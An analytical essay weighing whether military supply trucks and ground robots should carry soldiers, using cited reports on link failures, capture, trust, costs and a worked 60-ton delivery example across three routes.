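People often cite evidence for one claim in support of another. In *Autonomous Trucking*, D'Agostino and Fuller (2026) reviewed research and interviewed experts, and concluded that people will remain integral to automated trucking, including driverless trucking. A driverless truck has nobody in the cab, so their conclusion supports keeping people somewhere in the system, but not keeping a soldier in every cab.

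### When the software or the link fails

The best reason for keeping someone aboard is that a soldier in the seat can get a halted truck moving within seconds, as McKay argued in 2020, and a halted convoy is an easy target.

Even strong supporters of automation accept part of this argument. Luber and Navas (2025), two US reserve officers, want the Pentagon to stop buying ground vehicles that have no autonomous features. But in *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*, they also call autonomous driving software brittle in rare, critical situations, such as when a bomb is partly buried or an injured soldier is lying in the road. There is little realistic combat data for training the software.

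Military trucks also lack many of the aids available to civilian ones. In GPS World's *Developing systems to automate moving groups of trucks*, Bernard Theisen, who heads a US Army ground robotics division, says civilian trucks can use centimetre-accurate maps, mobile phone networks and excellent satellite signals, and that he "would love to have all that information".

But a truck does not necessarily need someone aboard when its software cannot interpret a scene, because a remote operator can also steer around a barrier if the video is clear and the link works. If the software misses the injured soldier, a person monitoring it may miss them too, since attention fades within minutes. Someone aboard helps most when the truck has stopped, the link is down and waiting is dangerous. None of the published trials shows how often these conditions coincide.

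Another, less discussed advantage of human drivers is that they don't need radar or lidar, which emit signals an enemy can detect. Perry warns that these sensors make a convoy easier to find, and Luber and Navas add that a force trying to stay hidden may have to switch them off. Followers that use only cameras avoid the problem, but dust or smoke can hide the truck in front.

Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine who writes for the Modern War Institute, operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. He once spent nearly 40 minutes inching it down a shallow ravine while the rest of his team sat exposed. Buildings and ditches regularly cut the link to the robot, and losing the link was the team's most common cause of mission failure. When that happened, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

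This is good evidence for having someone nearby, and it also shows how dangerous that can be. It has little bearing on whether people should ride in the trucks, because the bomb still needed disarming after the robot failed, while a supply truck that loses its link needs only a driver. Software may eventually be good enough to drive it.

In *Moving With Less Exposure* (2026), business consultant Alex Solis describes supply vehicles that use their own sensors and stored route information to drive without a constant connection. In Ukraine, the Lava regiment's robot came close to this on one prepared route.

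According to a RAND commentary of April 2026, autonomous driving across a battlefield is hard to do routinely because it takes a great deal of computing. Putting the computers on the robot makes it more expensive and complex, while putting them elsewhere leaves it dependent on a communications link.

### Breakdowns, looting and capture

A driver may notice a fault before it stops the truck. FreightWaves' *Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions* makes this point about driverless trucks in Texas, arguing that drivers see, hear, smell and feel things that sensors do not fully replicate. For example, a driver might smell an overheating brake and pull over in time. This is a reason to keep someone aboard, though an inexpensive temperature sensor on each brake would also detect that particular fault.

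A stopped truck needs people to get it moving again, but they need not have travelled with it. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*, reports that two local people on bicycles stopped and used a rope to pull the robot free. An army cannot rely on passers-by, so it has to decide in advance who will come.

Marc Dibernardo, the senior sergeant of a supply battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division, and Dave Rowland, a retired colonel, argue in Modern War Institute's *Autonomous Ground Vehicles and the Sustainment Problem* that a supply battalion can cope with a new vehicle more easily than with unclear responsibility for repairing and recovering it.

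Machines may do some of the recovery. According to Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings*, a Ukrainian robot company is building a robot to retrieve others that are stuck or damaged. DefenseScoop's *Vehicle recovery mission* reports that the US Army is also looking at autonomous recovery robots. Recovering a loaded PLS truck would take a far more powerful machine than the ones Ukrainian crews already use to tow light robots.

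An unguarded truck may also lose its cargo to looters. There seems to be no well-documented public case of this happening to an uncrewed military supply truck, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low, because few such trucks have driven through populated areas without soldiers nearby.

There is better evidence that enemies want to capture the vehicles themselves. A Russian think tank offered a reward for a THeMIS, an Estonian-made robot that Ukraine uses to clear mines and carry cargo. In February 2024 it doubled the reward to two million rubles, about $22,000. SOFX's *Russian Forces Claim to Capture Estonian-Made THeMIS Robot in Ukraine* also reports that Russian forces later claimed to have captured one.

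Bates and Akram (2020), in *Driverless Vehicle Security for Military Applications*, suggest assessing the threats to supply vehicles by what an enemy wants to achieve. This helps to show when a guard would be useful:

- **Stealing the cargo:** armed soldiers nearby can prevent this. A lone driver probably cannot, and may become a captive, as Hamill did in 2004.
- **Studying the technology:** someone has to recover or destroy the vehicle. An army can also limit the loss by keeping secret equipment out of vehicles it expects to lose.
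- **Taking control by cyberattack:** Luber and Navas warn of hostile takeover and call for encrypted links and software that detects intruders, which would protect the vehicle better than a guard.
- **Sending the vehicle back as a weapon:** Ukraine already drives robots full of explosives into Russian positions, so an enemy could do the same with a captured cargo robot. Guarding against this is a job for the troops it would approach, who need a way to tell whether a returning robot is still theirs.

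Captain Connor James, a US Army company commander, suggests in *Let's Make Innovative Ideas* (2026) using a disabled robot's position as a reference point for artillery or other fire while a drone watches it. Enemy soldiers might then hesitate to approach the robot. But the people who come for the cargo could be hungry civilians, whom the law forbids attacking, so near a village the threat of fire is a poor substitute for a guard.

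### Responsibility for force

If a convoy may have to use force, a person should be responsible for the decision to use it. News Anyway quotes a Ukrainian robot commander, call sign Grek, who says robots can do the most dangerous work while people supply "judgment, control, and responsibility". Luber and Navas write that commanders must be willing to accept responsibility for what autonomous vehicles do if soldiers die.

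Neither statement requires anyone to be in the truck. US policy requires human judgment over the use of force but does not specify where that person must be, and a remote operator can wait when a frightened driver might shoot. The argument from responsibility therefore mainly supports having someone who can intervene, which a remote operator can do only while the communications link works.

Having a person nearby still offers more ways to avoid using force. A soldier at the scene can talk to a crowd, find out what it wants and perhaps persuade a village elder to clear the road. A remote operator with a loudspeaker can try, but would find it harder to judge the crowd's mood.

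### Will the troops trust an empty truck?

Soldiers who depend on a delivery may trust a driver more than software. A driver can promise to get through, improvise on the way and explain a delay. Luber and Navas report that many soldiers hesitate to rely on autonomous vehicles because the vehicles choose routes and avoid obstacles without showing why.

The 82nd Airborne's 3rd Brigade's use of four autonomous vehicles in 2026 suggests that soldiers can quickly come to trust them. In a large live-fire exercise and a training rotation, soldiers loaded a vehicle, entered a destination and let it drive itself there. According to Dibernardo and Rowland, the vehicles made more than 50 autonomous runs, several of them over nine kilometres. They cut the time needed to distribute supplies on a drop zone by 52 percent and, in one case, cut the time needed to collect parachuted bundles from 24 hours to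 eight.

On one run, a vehicle carried supplies eight kilometres to a sniper team that had gone 36 hours without food, while another served as a decoy. As more soldiers saw the vehicles work, more units asked to use them.

These results are encouraging, but the article does not give the number of failed runs. Even 50 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Dibernardo and Rowland also leave open how the vehicles would cope with dense woods, mud and deep ruts, which are common where troops most need supplies.

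Soldiers in Ukraine may have less reason to compare a robot with a driver. A platoon commander told Euromaidan Press that nobody had been able to supply one position for ten days until a robot crew got 200 kilograms through. Soldiers cut off for that long would presumably trust any vehicle that reached them.

Trust is therefore a stronger reason to demand reliable deliveries and honest information about delays than to put someone in the cab. An operator can tell the waiting troops that a robot is stuck and when the next one will leave. Planners of an automated supply system could easily forget to assign this small job.

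### The case for taking crews out

The main argument against crews is that they can be killed or captured. It is strongest for ordinary cargo trucks, where all the deaths of 9 April 2004 occurred. In April 2019, self-driving PLS trucks drove past the crowd at Fort Bliss, Texas, during a vehicle dedication ceremony for 16 fallen soldiers from the Army's truck-driving specialty. Mathews writes that uncrewed vehicles would relieve commanders of one of their gravest decisions, ordering soldiers into danger.

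Solis describes the same benefit, saying that uncrewed vehicles separate the decision to resupply from the risk of doing so. The separation is rarely complete, because people still load, launch, unload and recover the vehicles. If commanders send more deliveries because each one seems safe, those people will be exposed more often.

Removing only some of the crews can make the remaining crews more attractive targets. The C4ISRNET opinion article *What commercial autonomous technology can do for US Army modernization* argues that a crewed lead truck becomes a high-value target because its loss could endanger the whole convoy. This argument is weaker for convoys like those at Fort Polk, where another truck could take over the lead.

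Crews also need rest. Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that exhausted crews often limit supply in large US exercises. Uncrewed vehicles still have operators who get tired. Frontliner describes every night at the controls as exhausting and tense, even at a relatively safe distance. But operators can hand over to someone else in the middle of a trip.

Crews can also be shot by their own side. James points out that delivering supplies to troops in a firefight takes detailed coordination to prevent this. Using an uncrewed vehicle makes the coordination simpler, and if the vehicle breaks down, nobody has to rush out to rescue a crew.

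The shortage of personnel matters most to Ukraine. The commander of a robot unit in the Khartiia corps, call sign Mathematician, says the Ukrainian army could not exist without robots now. But Luber and Navas warn of a "one robot, two soldiers" problem, in which a robot takes more people to run than it replaces, and RAND's commentary also predicts no drastic saving in personnel. In Ukraine, robots save labour compared with carrying supplies on foot, but not compared with using pickups.

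In *Army G-4 Charts the Course for Autonomous Watercraft* (2026), the US Army's logistics staff avoid promising a saving from autonomous supply boats. They write that "Autonomy is not about replacing Soldiers, it is about protecting them." This claim is more cautious than saying that robots will solve a shortage of people, and it has better evidence behind it.

An army can also abandon a vehicle that has no crew, if it can afford to. James gives a price of $8,000 to $20,000 for the Ukrainian Vepr and about $100,000 for early versions of a US Army robot, the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport. The American robot costs about five to twelve times as much per vehicle, but it carries 2,000 pounds and the Vepr only 600, so it costs about one and a half to four times as much per pound of capacity. However, losing one American robot also means losing more cargo.

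Even cheap robots become expensive to use when they are lost often. Mathematician says a robot may survive 20 missions in some areas but only three or four in his. At $20,000 per robot, losses would average $1,000 a mission in the safer areas and $5,000 to $6,700 in his.

In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops post video of damaged ground robot being evacuated* (2026), soldiers who recovered a damaged robot near Pokrovsk called such machines expensive and often expendable. The soldiers still try not to leave robots in the contested zone, because a repaired robot can save more lives. "Expendable" is best understood to mean that soldiers may leave a robot behind when fetching it would be too dangerous.

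### One load, three routes

Suppose an army has to move 60 tons of food, water and ammunition, which fits on four PLS trucks without trailers. Ordinary crews would put eight soldiers in the cabs. RAND's minimal manning would reduce that to five, and using uncrewed trucks behind a crewed leader would reduce it to two.

The table gives the likely advice from each side. Only James and RAND made recommendations for cases close to these, so the other entries are inferred from more general arguments.

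| Route | Advice from those who would keep people | Advice from those who would remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded rear highway | Ordinary crewed trucks, which James considers most efficient in fairly secure areas | Self-driving trucks without a crewed leader, the approach C4ISRNET favours |
| Contested road with roadside bombs | A crewed leader and one soldier in each follower, as RAND recommends | Empty trucks, or many small vehicles on several routes, as Luber and Navas suggest |
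| Drone-watched final stretch | Nobody aboard, but soldiers nearby to launch, unload and recover robots | Cheap robots that the army can afford to lose, with operators well back |

The danger is low on the rear highway, so the choice between crewed and uncrewed trucks depends mostly on cost and labour. Trucks can already drive themselves on some civilian roads. Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that the company Bot delivered a commercial load over 230 miles between Houston and Dallas with nobody aboard. The trip cost $1.89 a mile, compared with $2.26 for a truck with a driver, which saved about $85 in total.

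That is too little to justify much risk or new equipment for four military trucks. The army would keep its drivers, who can also handle the cargo, unless it had too few of them or wanted the trucks to run day and night. In either case, automation would make sense if the highway had good maps and a reliable network, the authorities had approved the software and a tow truck could arrive quickly. If saboteurs began attacking the highway, the army would have to treat it as a contested road.

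**On the contested road**, a monitor in each follower adds to the risk from bombs but may reduce the risk from long halts. A rough comparison for each trip is:

casualties among monitors = chance that a bomb hits a follower × casualties per hit

casualties from longer halts = number of halts × chance that the extra delay leads to an attack × casualties per attack

Suppose a bomb hits a follower on one trip in 50 and kills or wounds its monitor. Keeping a monitor on board then leads to an average of 0.02 casualties per trip. Suppose also that each trip has two halts that a monitor could end quickly, that without a monitor the extra delay at one halt in 400 leads to an attack, and that each such attack causes four casualties. Removing the monitor then also leads to an average of 0.02 casualties per trip, so the two arrangements are equally dangerous.

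These numbers are invented, and an army would need to measure the real ones. If better software halved the number of halts, leaving the followers empty would be safer. If jamming stopped remote operators from helping and doubled the number of long halts, keeping monitors in the followers would be safer.

On current evidence, it would be reasonable to leave the follower vehicles uncrewed on roads where bombs are the main threat, but keep their cabs and send a recovery team with the escorts. The Army seems to be moving towards sending fewer people on such roads. Molinelli reports that Project Sustainment's medium-sized robots are for "high-risk delivery routes".

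There is little disagreement about taking crews off the final stretch. A Ukrainian brigade says in UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Soldiers Show Evacuation of Their Wounded Robot Comrade From the Frontline* that "there are routes where no armored vehicle can go anymore." The difficulty is how little each robot can carry. At 600 pounds per trip, delivering 60 tons would take 200 trips, which would occupy 100 soldiers for five days if each team of five made two trips a day.

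The number of robots lost would also vary widely, depending on how many missions each one survived. If each lasted 20 missions, the army would lose about ten, worth $80,000 to $200,000 at the Vepr's price. If each lasted only three or four, it would lose 50 to 67, worth roughly $400,000 to $1.3 million.

Commanders would therefore leave most of the 60 tons at a depot and send forward only what the troops needed soon. James estimates that a 600-pound load is about a day's food or half a day's water for an airborne infantry company, so supplying both would take three trips a day, with more trips for ammunition. Aerial drones could carry urgent items, but the models James describes lift 220 to 440 pounds and cost $82,000 to $110,000 each, so losing one would be expensive.

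A few circumstances could justify putting people back on this stretch. In thick fog, when attack drones cannot fly, a driver in a fast pickup could deliver in one trip what would take a robot two. A wounded soldier who needs constant care might need a medic aboard, even if the vehicle needs no driver. Both are decisions for a commander who knows that day's weather, drone activity and casualties, and who may have to change the plan if the fog lifts early.
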